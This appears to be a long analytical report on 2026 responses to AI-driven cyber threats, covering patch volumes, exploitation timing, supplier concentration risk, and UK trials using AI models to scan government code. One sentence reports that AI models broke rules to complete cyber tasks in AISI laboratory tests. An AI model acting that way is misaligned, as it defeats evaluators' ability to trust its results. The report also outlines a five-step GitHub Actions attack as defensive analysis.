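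This view is sound because an AI model still needs a way in, and it cannot use the internet to reach a server that is not connected to it. FIIG admitted that following its own policies could have prevented some or all of the theft. But that attack took place in 2023, so it shows the value of the basics only against older methods. AISI's Zero Energy results are less encouraging, since good settings and automated protection did not stop OpenAI's newest models. The basics probably still stop many ordinary criminals, but a company that expects an attacker with the best models also needs people who can spot an intruder and respond.

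"Faster" is also vague, as none of the four appeals gave companies a deadline in days for installing urgent patches. Yet CISA, the American cyber defence agency and a signatory of the Five Eyes statement, had just cut the limit for fixing serious flaws in US government networks to three days, according to Satter. A single deadline for all companies would have suited few factories or water plants, but the agencies could have suggested one for internet-facing office systems.

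A more serious difficulty was that many companies had heard this advice before and not followed it. Only about 35,000 organisations held Cyber Essentials, less than 1% of Britain's more than five million businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. Another letter alone was unlikely to change this.

The pledge, which the government launched on 7 July, added deadlines. Signatories promise to join Early Warning within a month, register for a tool that checks suppliers' certificates within two months, and train every board member within three. But signing is voluntary, and the companies most willing to sign may be those that already take security seriously. Kendall and Jarvis had also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports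 that in late November the government had still not published it and was aiming for 9 December.

Australia's regulators followed up more closely. ASIC commissioner Simone Constant said in May that firms' preparedness varied widely, according to Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026). At the roundtables, participants said boards had become more involved, and some larger firms arranged workshops to help smaller ones. APRA and ASIC then published questions for boards, along with the evidence that would support a good answer. They told directors, for example, to treat it as a "priority gap" if their first debate about whether to shut down a system would take place during an attack.

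The regulators did not publish how many boards had discussed ASIC's letter or whether firms were patching faster. In August, three months after the letter, Constant was still telling boards that they "must move beyond awareness", according to ASIC.

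## June to September 2026: faster patching and the risk of simultaneous failure

Most of the governments that wrote to company leaders in the spring told them to patch faster. By the autumn companies also had far more flaws to deal with, because software makers were using AI to search their own products. These searches should eventually make software safer, but they can raise the risk for a time, because attackers can learn from every patch where a flaw was, and operators can safely install only a limited number of updates. A hurried update can also take down the service it is meant to protect. If many companies depend on the same software or supplier, they may all fail at the same time.

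### The NCSC's "patch wave"

On 1 May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their software, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He blamed technical debt, the outdated or insecure code that builds up when companies put quick development ahead of long-term security. Skilled people using AI could now find flaws in this code that had gone unnoticed for years. Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" in every type of software, Computer Weekly reported.

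The NCSC advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where possible and prepare to patch more often. It added that some old technology might no longer be viable if nobody could secure it.

In July, Microsoft warned customers to expect more Windows updates because it was using AI agents to look for zero-days. The table shows how many flaws Microsoft fixed in each monthly release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) and, for the last two months, Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The worldwide figures come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which counts new entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of flaws.

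| 2026 | Flaws fixed by Microsoft | Flaws published worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| April | 164 | 5,649 |
| May | 120 | 6,824 |
| June | 200 | 7,815 |
| July | 570 | 9,756 |
| August | 400 | 12,252 |
| September | 974 | 14,922 |
| October | More than 1,400 | 17,001 |
| November | 1,093 | 17,223 |

A year earlier Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month. The Record reported that the company's total for 2026 had passed 5,100 by November, compared with a previous annual high of around 1,250. Monthly counts vary between outlets, partly because some include flaws in Microsoft's browser and other companies' components. The worldwide catalogue of software flaws gained 106,057 entries from January to November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025.

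Some of the increase reflects changes in reporting. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that CVE publications up to April were 46% above a February forecast, almost entirely because two organisations were issuing many more records. These reporting changes cannot explain the whole rise. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high-severity and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations and found about 2,500 in July, five times the highest monthly count before Mythos. It thought that easier discovery was almost certainly part of the cause and that people were probably also looking harder.

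### How a patch helps attackers

A published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the new version of the software with the old. Customers who install the patch are safer, but those who haven't are in more danger than before, when perhaps only the software's maker knew about the flaw.

Comparing two versions of a program used to take scarce expertise, because companies usually publish only machine code, which is hard for people to read. The benchmark *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work by giving them a vulnerable program and its patched version, without the source code or a description of the flaw.

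Evidence from phones suggests that slow patching already leaves room for such attacks. Google's Android phones use Linux at their core, so a fix to Linux has to pass through Google before it reaches them. In *Aftershock* (2026), an AI agent with no guidance on how to exploit Linux flaws turned them into 17 working exploits that together covered the whole period from the Pixel 9's release in August 2024 to October 2026. The researchers concluded that the existing process for passing on patches could not keep pace with automated exploit development, but noted that defenders could use the same method to check patches and decide which bugs to fix first.

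*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, cites earlier research finding that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a flaw is disclosed or patched. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argued that AI-assisted discovery of flaws could still have a positive effect in the longer term if suppliers use it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Both can be true, because a supplier that removes a flaw before releasing a product leaves no exposure window and spares every customer the work of a later patch.

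### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The exploitation figures for 2026 are less alarming than the patch volumes. The security company VulnCheck identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

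| First evidence of exploitation | Number of flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the benefit of faster patching. If patches had been available when the flaws were published, a company that installed each one within a month would have fixed 61% of the flaws before the first known attack. Patching within a day would have added at most another 15%. For the remaining 23%, no patching schedule would have reliably prevented the first attack. The estimate is generous to slow patchers because earlier attacks may have gone unrecorded.

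Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a much more worrying figure, estimating that the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days. Attacks therefore began, on average, a week before the patch came out. In 2018 the average was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google measures from the release of the patch and takes a mean, whereas VulnCheck measures from publication and takes a median. Both sets of figures show that many attacks come too early for patching to stop them.

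Attacks had not grown nearly as fast as the number of published flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited AI with helping to find. VulnCheck called the impact of AI so far "real but modest".

Its data end in June, though, before the largest patch releases, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces months later. At the end of August, The Record reported that there was still no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November and knew of attacks on one of them, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026).

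The lull may not last. The Australian Signals Directorate warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would lag many months behind the best models (iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). Attackers can also succeed with only a few flaws if organisations are slow to install the fixes. In August they were combining two flaws to break into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had fixed one in July and the other in August, so organisations behind on updates were at risk, according to Help Net Security's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

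### When patches outrun the people who install them

Suppose a company receives 120 patches a month but can safely install only 100, because each needs testing and a time when the service can stop. The backlog grows by 20 a month:

(120 − 100) × 6 = 120 patches after six months.

If the company installs patches in order of arrival, the next one will wait about 36 days, even though the staff are working as fast as they did at the start. If twice as many patches arrive each month, 240, the backlog after six months is 840, which is seven times as large. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) reports the same pattern in a more detailed simulation, in which backlogs grew rapidly once discoveries exceeded repair capacity.

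One Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, so the work of patching does not rise in proportion to the number of flaws. Microsoft's 1,093 fixes in November, for example, did not require 1,093 installations. But an update with more changes is harder to test, and a company often cannot install the urgent fixes without the rest.

The order of work matters as much as the amount. If six of the 120 patches each month are urgent and the company installs them first, they hardly wait and the backlog consists of less important ones. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) applied this idea to repair records from two software projects. Doing the most severe work first, with no extra capacity, would have cut the wait for critical repairs by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. These estimates are for developers who repair code, not operators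 who install patches. Stucke also found that organisations cannot always move people to the longest queue, because the work may need someone who knows that system.

The American agency CISA adopted a similar approach on 10 June, in the directive that introduced its three-day limit. The directive tells federal agencies to ask four questions about a flaw:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
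- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would it give them total control of the system?

An agency that answers yes to all four has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. For the least urgent flaws, the agency can wait for the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for an upgrade (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*).

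Three days is still a demanding target. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median repair took 43 days to finish, according to CyberScoop. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline and expected such deadlines to be frequent. In August, 21 of 31 listed flaws carried one, according to Bassill (2026).

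The exploited flaw in Microsoft's November release shows why severity scores alone are a poor guide to what to patch first. It affected Outlook and scored 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium, while 63 flaws in the same release were critical. A company that patched in order of severity would have fixed those 63 before the only flaw under attack.

Operators also have less help with this sorting now. Since 15 April the US National Vulnerability Database has prioritised flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. It still lists other flaws but does not schedule them for immediate analysis. A power company that uses obscure industrial software may therefore have to assess new flaws on its own.

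### Ten banks and one supplier

A company that patches well can still lose its services because a supplier fails. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. In one case, each bank runs its own systems and the outages are independent. In the other, all ten rely on one supplier, and an outage at the supplier stops every bank.

| In a given month | Ten independent banks | Ten banks with one supplier |
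|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two are down | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero | 1% |

If the ten banks are independent, at least one of them has an outage far more often than a shared supplier would (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%), but customers can usually pay with a card from another bank. When a shared supplier has an outage, every customer of the ten banks loses a service.

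Each bank would assess its own risk as 1% in both cases. It may be right to prefer the shared supplier. If the supplier's specialists reduce the risk to 0.1%, each bank is ten times safer, but there is a 0.1% chance each month that all ten fail together. Only someone looking at the whole sector can see this danger, so financial regulators have good reason to take an interest in it.

Banks in a real sector fall between these extremes because they have some faults of their own and share others. Two banks that have never shared a supplier may still run the same operating system. If regulators tell both to install urgent patches within a day, a faulty patch to that system may take both down on the same night.

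### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August about the danger of simultaneous failure. The FSB (2026) published the letter on 31 August. Financial authorities had been calling in individual banks since April, but Bailey's letter was about the system that connects them.

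Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI. He said the models might change the speed, scale and cost of attacks, and that the financial system relies on "highly concentrated third-party service providers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. An attack on one provider could damage confidence in the whole system. Markets were already fragile because of government debt, private credit and investors who had borrowed heavily to buy shares. Bailey warned that a large shock, or several together, could trigger problems in more than one of these areas at once, according to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of his letter.

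Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. This is harder than preparing for an ordinary outage because a bank's recovery plan may depend on its supplier sending engineers or a second supplier taking over. Neither is safe to assume when many other banks need the same help at once.

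Bailey wrote that firms should also be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on blank machines in case attackers have destroyed the operating systems as well as the data. Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which an attack overwrites the hard drives of financial infrastructure and restoring the systems could take years. Large numbers of customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money.

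He asked governments to support the safe and responsible release of AI models, because many countries have no safeguards for it. The FSB's own commitments were less definite. The Record reported that the FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. In its press release, the FSB said only that it "is looking at what steps it can take, within its mandate and expertise", and gave no date for any result.

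The FSB is an advisory body, so national supervisors would have to turn Bailey's requests into exercises or rules. In his letter, Bailey added to the spring's advice to patch faster by recognising that doing so could itself create "operational and resilience challenges" if firms' testing and recovery did not keep up.

### Patching fast without breaking the service

The best-known faulty update came from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals. The update was routine data for detecting attacks, not a patch, but it shows what can happen when thousands of organisations receive the same faulty update almost at once.

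Organisations have to weigh the risk of an attack if they patch slowly against the risk of causing an outage if they patch hastily, and the balance depends on the flaw. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing gateway, a few hours without the gateway will usually do less harm than an intruder. If the flaw is in an internal payment system that outsiders cannot reach, a bank has good reason to test the patch for another week.

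Staged rollout, which Singapore's government recommended to operators in May, limits the damage from a faulty patch. A bank with 1,000 servers might patch ten, watch them for a day and then patch the rest. A faulty patch would then take down ten servers instead of 1,000, but the other 990 would stay exposed for an extra day. Ivanti, which sells patching software, suggests patching internet-facing systems first and those deeper in the network second. That order gives the earliest protection to the systems attackers are most likely to strike. But the first machines to receive an untested patch may then be the ones customers use, so the bank should start with a few of those.

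Installing an update in stages within each bank does little to reduce the risk of simultaneous failure across the sector if every bank starts on the same evening. A supplier can release the update to a few customers first, and supervisors could agree that some banks will wait a day when the flaw is not urgent.

Rollback, which the Singaporean government also recommended, has to be tested in advance because some updates change data in ways the old version cannot read. Rolling back also restores the flaw while the published patch is already helping attackers. The organisation then needs a compensating control, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Engineers might switch off the faulty feature, accept connections only from known addresses or take the system off the internet. Under CISA's directive, taking a system off the internet can change the deadline for repairing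 it.

Compensating controls also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. In Faghani's simulation, dividing up a network whose machines depend on a few central ones could limit the spread of an intrusion more than faster patching alone, and combining the two was the strongest defence. Whitehouse similarly said in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that "patch faster" would get organisations only so far and that they should also expose fewer systems to the internet.

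### Why industrial systems need a different plan

Much of this advice assumes that operators can restart a machine whenever they want. Patches for operational technology (OT) usually have to wait for a planned shutdown. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance twice a year and receives five patches a month for its controllers. By each shutdown, 30 patches are waiting, and the average patch has waited three months. Hiring more engineers would not shorten the wait, because it depends on how often the plant shuts down.

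Rollback is also less useful, because putting the old software back on a controller does not undo the wrong dose of chlorine that the faulty version sent into the water. Only a utility with at least two similar plants can stage a patch, by installing it at one and watching that plant before patching the other.

CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt its directive's approach, according to AFCEA. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed the directive on to its members. The directive's four questions suit OT better than a single deadline would, because a controller that isn't reachable from the internet is less urgent to patch than an exposed one, and some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade.

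The owner has to be sure that attackers cannot reach the controller. A contractor's forgotten remote-login server, like the one at the fictional Northbank Water, would expose it, and an intruder in the office network may find another route. For plants that cannot patch for months, checking these connections and monitoring their traffic will often reduce the risk more than bringing the next shutdown forward by a week.

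## June to December 2026: Britain tests AI tools on government code

An organisation that writes its own software can find and fix flaws in it without outside help, whereas the owner of a water plant usually has to wait for a manufacturer's patch. In spring 2026 the British government began to search its own code with the kind of AI models it was warning companies about. By June, teams from nine public organisations had reported 407 findings. By December the total was 1,352 across 18 departments, and ministers had committed £24 million to extend the work. The trials are a step forward because they produced figures, which most of the spring's letters and meetings did not, but the government has published too few details to show how much safer its services are.

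The main source on the first trial is *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study published in June by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department. GC3 ran the trial under the Government Cyber Action Plan of 6 January, which predates Mythos and covers the public sector. The delayed National Cyber Action Plan is a separate document. In the statement introducing the January plan (UK Parliament, *Government Cyber Action Plan*, 2026), the minister recalled an attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for hospitals. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

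### Choosing the code

GC3 had the teams scan code repositories that were already public. A repository stores a program's source code and a record of every change to it. Since 2017, British public bodies have generally had to publish the code they develop, to cut costs and let outsiders improve it, according to *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026).

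The teams could start most quickly with public code, which had already been checked before publication and needed little further review before they sent it to the models. Before a department can send secret code to an AI company, it has to decide whether the company may see it.

The choice also limits what the results can show. Government systems that hold the most sensitive data may well run on closed code, which the first trial left out. That code could be in better condition because departments guard it closely, or worse because no outsider has read it. Source code also does not show how engineers have set up the machines that run it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a separate two-week trial in which it looked for setup mistakes in its own cloud systems.

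### Scanning with a model

The teams met in person every week for a month at hackathons, events where people build and try out software together. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. GC3 gave the teams access to AI models and let them build their own tools, so that each week they could copy what had worked best the week before.

One team ran every repository through six AI agents in turn: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding that the service had a backup mechanism.

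Another team began with conventional scanners, which apply fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same code. Gitleaks, for example, looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in their files. The team gave the scanners' results to a model as leads. The model then read the code, compared it with standard catalogues of software weaknesses and tried to combine separate flaws into a route an attacker could follow. A last stage checked whether each finding was plausible.

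One department had already audited hundreds of its services. It turned the lessons into five Claude Skills (reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude models) so that anyone running a scan would apply the same checks to each repository.

GC3 did not list the models used, but the Claude Skills show that at least one department used Claude. GC3 concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. It said many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when given narrow tasks within a fixed sequence. GC3 published no scores to support this, although it said AISI's research was consistent with it.

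If GC3 is right, a department that loses access to one model can switch to another without losing much. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* on 15 June that a new American export ban had locked all non-American users out of Anthropic's most powerful models.

### Checking, ranking and repairing

Models produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them. On the team with six agents, a person checked every line of the results, rechecked whether outsiders could reach the flaws, and dealt with the false alarms. GC3 did not say whether all the teams were this thorough, and it published no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models sometimes broke the rules to complete cyber tasks in AISI's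 separate laboratory tests, but GC3 reported no such behaviour from the hackathons.

GC3 described one of the flaws in detail. It was in a repository that supports a major government digital service and uses GitHub Actions, a tool that automatically runs tasks such as testing a proposed change to the code. GitHub normally restricts these tasks when the proposal comes from a stranger. An attacker could have got around this in five steps:

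1. The attacker posts a specially worded comment under a proposed change that is already open.
2. The comment starts the automatic tasks. The usual protection does not apply, because it covers proposals from strangers but not comments.
3. The software copies text from the comment into its deployment settings.
4. A later task runs that text as a command.
5. The command collects secret keys from the machine, which the attacker can use to tamper with proposed changes or alter who counts as a trusted contributor.

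To judge how urgent such a flaw is, the team has to know what the keys give access to. These keys might have let an outsider take over the repository of a major public service, so the flaw was urgent. GC3 said that models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which conventional scanners cannot do, but that the best findings still relied heavily on human experts who knew the wider context.

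Confirmed flaws went into the departments' ordinary repair queues, where they competed with a growing number of patches for bought software. Departments gave priority to critical and high-risk flaws that they judged an attacker could exploit in practice. A department that runs its own website can protect every visitor by correcting the code once, which is an advantage over a company that patches Windows. GC3 said departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. It did not say how long the repairs took.

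The departments already knew about some of the 407 vulnerabilities and had compensating controls in place for them. Muncaster called the others zero-days, but a zero-day in one department's website usually endangers far fewer systems than one in a telecom operator's firewall.

### What £13,000 paid for

The month's scanning cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding (13,000 ÷ 407). On 2 June, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models were finding flaws in government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). Employing a skilled tester for even one week would cost far more than £32.

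The £13,000 spent on tokens does not include staff time. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check a suspected flaw, at £50 an hour. Checking 407 of them would cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens. If two out of three suspected flaws were false alarms, engineers would have to check 1,221 to find 407 real ones, at a cost of £122,100. The false-positive rate therefore affects the total cost much more than the price of the model does, and other organisations would need that figure most before copying the trial.

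The low token price also helps attackers, who can download the same public code. They have less checking to do, because they need only one working flaw, while a department must deal with every serious one.

### From 407 findings to 1,352

Later official totals were larger. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that the flaws were spread across 18 departments, and the government confirmed this the same day.

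*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the larger programme, which it calls Project Dromos. It gives totals of 1,352 findings and 548 repositories. Chapman says the repository count also appeared in October's ministerial statement.

The 1,352 findings very probably include the hackathons' 407. The Cabinet Office linked its sentence about the two pilots to GC3's case study, and GC3 had said in June that a second phase would follow. Including the 407 would mean the teams made another 945 findings after the hackathons (1,352 − 407). No official appears to have used 1,759, which would be the total if the two counts were separate.

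The two phases are hard to compare. GC3 counted "organisations", while the later figures are for departments, so the second phase may not have added nine new departments. GC3 planned to include closed code and more models in that phase, but the published totals do not separate closed code from public code. The Cabinet Office also credited the pilots with detecting possible threats, which is different from reading code, so much of the work in one phase may have been looking for intruders.

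The flaw reported in December that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed digital service may also have been known earlier. It closely resembles the GitHub Actions flaw that GC3 had described six months before. If they are the same, the government had already published and fixed the most alarming flaw in the December news.

### How to judge a count of vulnerabilities

The 1,352 findings across 548 repositories average about 2.5 per repository. This average is a poor guide to the risk, because it would be the same if 52 neglected repositories contained 26 flaws each and the other 496 contained none. In that case the government should concentrate on those 52, but if the flaws are spread evenly, it probably needs to change how all its developers work. A breakdown by department would help distinguish these cases, but Chapman reported that the government had not published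 one.

It also had not published a breakdown by severity. The 1,352 findings might include only ten serious flaws, such as ones that let strangers into a database, or several hundred. The rest might be minor, such as flaws that reveal which version of a program a website uses. The total also depends on how the teams counted. For example, they could have counted a faulty piece of code that appears in 20 repositories as one finding or as 20.

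Some of the 1,352 British findings may not be exploitable. The security company Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of software that connects AI models to other programs. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable, according to Oliveira and Fiser in *Hunt Them All*. At that rate, about 55 of the British findings would be exploitable. The true share is probably higher, because people had checked at least some of the findings before the teams counted them. But the Cabinet Office's word "potential" suggests that not all were confirmed.

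Comparing averages from different studies can be just as misleading. Secure Code Warrior tested 1,760 programs written by AI models and found an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities in each, 4.3 of them severe (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses*). British government code averaged 2.5 findings per repository, about a sixth as many. That code may be cleaner, but the British teams may also not have counted the flaw Secure Code Warrior found most often, which was programs writing sensitive information into their own log files.

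The size of the code also matters, because larger programs have more room for mistakes. The Canadian province of Alberta has published this figure for its own AI review. It covered 466 million lines in 3,400 repositories, most of which had never had a systematic security review, according to HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI to locate and fix cyber security* (2026). Without a similar figure for Britain, nobody can calculate the number of flaws per thousand lines.

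The published results also do not show how much the AI added. A department could have measured this by running conventional scanners on the same 548 repositories and counting the flaws that only the models found. One hackathon team came close when it ran scanners first and then gave the results to a model. Its records may well show which findings were new, and publishing the number of new findings would take very little work.

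If next year's scan finds more flaws, the code may have become worse, the models may have improved or the government may have searched more code. The number of serious flaws still open after 30 days would be a better measure of safety, since it falls only if departments repair them faster or write fewer of them.

### An outside researcher looks at the same kind of code

In November, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane published results from a separate search of public British government code. Kobie reported that Nesbitt-Smith used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which are commercially available models, and found problems such as exposed login details in two-thirds of 349 codebases at 33 public bodies. In *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, Lojo (2026) reported more than 100 serious flaws, apparently from the same research.

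| | Hackathons (June) | Both government pilots (December) | ControlPlane (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 9 organisations | 18 departments | 33 organisations |
| Codebases | Not published | 548 | 349 |
| Findings | 407 | 1,352 | Problems in two-thirds of codebases |
| Serious or critical | Some, number not published | Not published | More than 100 |
| Token cost | £13,000 | Not published | Not published |

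The clearest case concerned the Planning Inspectorate, which deals with planning appeals. It had left a credential for Microsoft's login service in code it published on GitHub, where anyone could see it for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed that the credential worked and gave access to all of the organisation's SharePoint sites.

Finding the Planning Inspectorate's credential may not have required frontier AI. Gitleaks and similar scanners are designed to find forgotten credentials, and one of the hackathon teams used Gitleaks. The government guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* also assumes that developers never put passwords or keys in any repository, public or private. The credential is therefore better evidence that a public body neglected an old precaution than that it needed a new tool. It also casts doubt on GC3's confidence in the checks that code goes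 through before publication.

The public evidence does not show that the government's own scans missed the flaws ControlPlane found. Many of the 33 organisations, possibly including the Planning Inspectorate, may have taken no part in the pilots. Even where the government and ControlPlane searched the same repository, developers may have introduced a flaw after the government's scan.

Comparing the two lists could, however, give a rough idea of how many flaws both searches missed. Suppose the government found 40 flaws in a set of repositories, Nesbitt-Smith found 30 in the same set, and 12 were on both lists. The government would have found 12 of Nesbitt-Smith's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there would be about 100 in total. The two searches together would have found 58 (40 + 30 − 12), leaving about 42 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly.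 For code, the estimate would probably be too low, because similar models tend to find and miss the same flaws.

### Should the code stay public?

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, hid its code after it received reports of vulnerabilities through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Other public bodies may want to do the same when they learn how easily AI can search their code. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* criticised NHS England's decision and pointed out that the government's guidance still favours publishing code by default. OpenSSF promotes security in open-source software, so it has a stake in the argument.

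Hiding code leaves its flaws in place, and anyone who copied a repository while it was public still has the flawed code. Hiding it also stops outside researchers from reporting new flaws. GC3 would have started more slowly if it had needed permission to show every repository to an AI company.

NHS England's decision is easier to defend as a temporary measure. If a hospital system has a serious flaw that will take a month to fix, hiding the code for that month may make the flaw harder to find, provided few people have copies. Over a longer period, openness helps defenders only if someone on their side scans the code and acts on the results. If a department publishes its code but never scans it, only outsiders will look for flaws, and some of them will be attackers.

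### "All critical flaws fixed"

The government said in December that departments had fixed every critical vulnerability found in the pilots and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. If that is accurate, the repairs are the programme's most valuable result, because each one removes a way into a public service.

The claim comes without a breakdown by severity, so the number of critical flaws could be five or 500. The ratings also depend on judgement, and a department under pressure might rate a hard-to-fix flaw as high rather than critical. In an October press release, the Cabinet Office wrote that the pilots had helped to "identify and fix" over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but elsewhere it said they had been "identified and addressed". A department can address a flaw by adding a compensating control or accepting the risk, which leaves the flaw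 in the code. A lack of evidence of exploitation is reassuring only if the services kept logs that would have recorded an attack.

The £24 million is meant to extend AI-powered defences to more systems, particularly higher-risk ones that support essential services and critical national infrastructure. It is more than 1,800 times what the hackathons spent on tokens, so most of it will presumably go on people, closed systems and repairs. That would fit GC3's experience, because the teams had more trouble checking and fixing flaws than finding them.

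In July the government also announced a more ambitious plan called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find flaws in old systems and coordinate repairs nationally, according to *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026). The pilots offer little evidence that such a system would work on that scale, since people still decided which flaws mattered and supervised the repairs.

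In October the government ordered dozens of official websites offline because of a newly discovered defect, according to *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026). The BBC and local councils were rushing to protect their services from the same defect, so it was probably in software that all of them used. A programme that searches only the code the government writes would not find such a flaw.

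In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Chapman reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered a review of the government's cyber defences after indications that the attackers may have used AI. It is not public how the attackers got in or whether the pilots had covered the systems involved.

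Code that the teams scanned in the spring will also need scanning again, because newer models, such as those that beat AISI's Zero Energy range, could find flaws in repositories where May's models found none.

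## July to December 2026: requests become binding rules

Between April and June, governments mostly made requests of companies, as in David Koh's May letter to Singaporean boards. From July, some governments began to turn similar advice into rules. Singapore went furthest, with a revised code of practice that CII owners must follow. Britain, the United States and Australia made less progress.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to act |
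|---|---|---|
| Singapore's revised code for CII | In force since 29 July, but most new duties start on 29 July 2027 | CII owners |
| Singapore's code for cloud services | Announced in July, apparently not yet issued | CII owners that use the cloud |
| Singapore's bill on data centres and cloud services | Parliament passed it on 7 October | Major providers |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Issued on 7 October, with start dates in 2027 and 2028 | Financial institutions |
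| AI amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A minister proposed them on 12 October | Not yet settled |
| US executive order on AI | An instruction to federal agencies | Federal agencies |
| Australia's critical infrastructure risk review | A government report without legal force | Nobody |
| Making AI a critical infrastructure sector in the US | A non-profit group's proposal | Nobody |

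### What Singapore's code asks of boards

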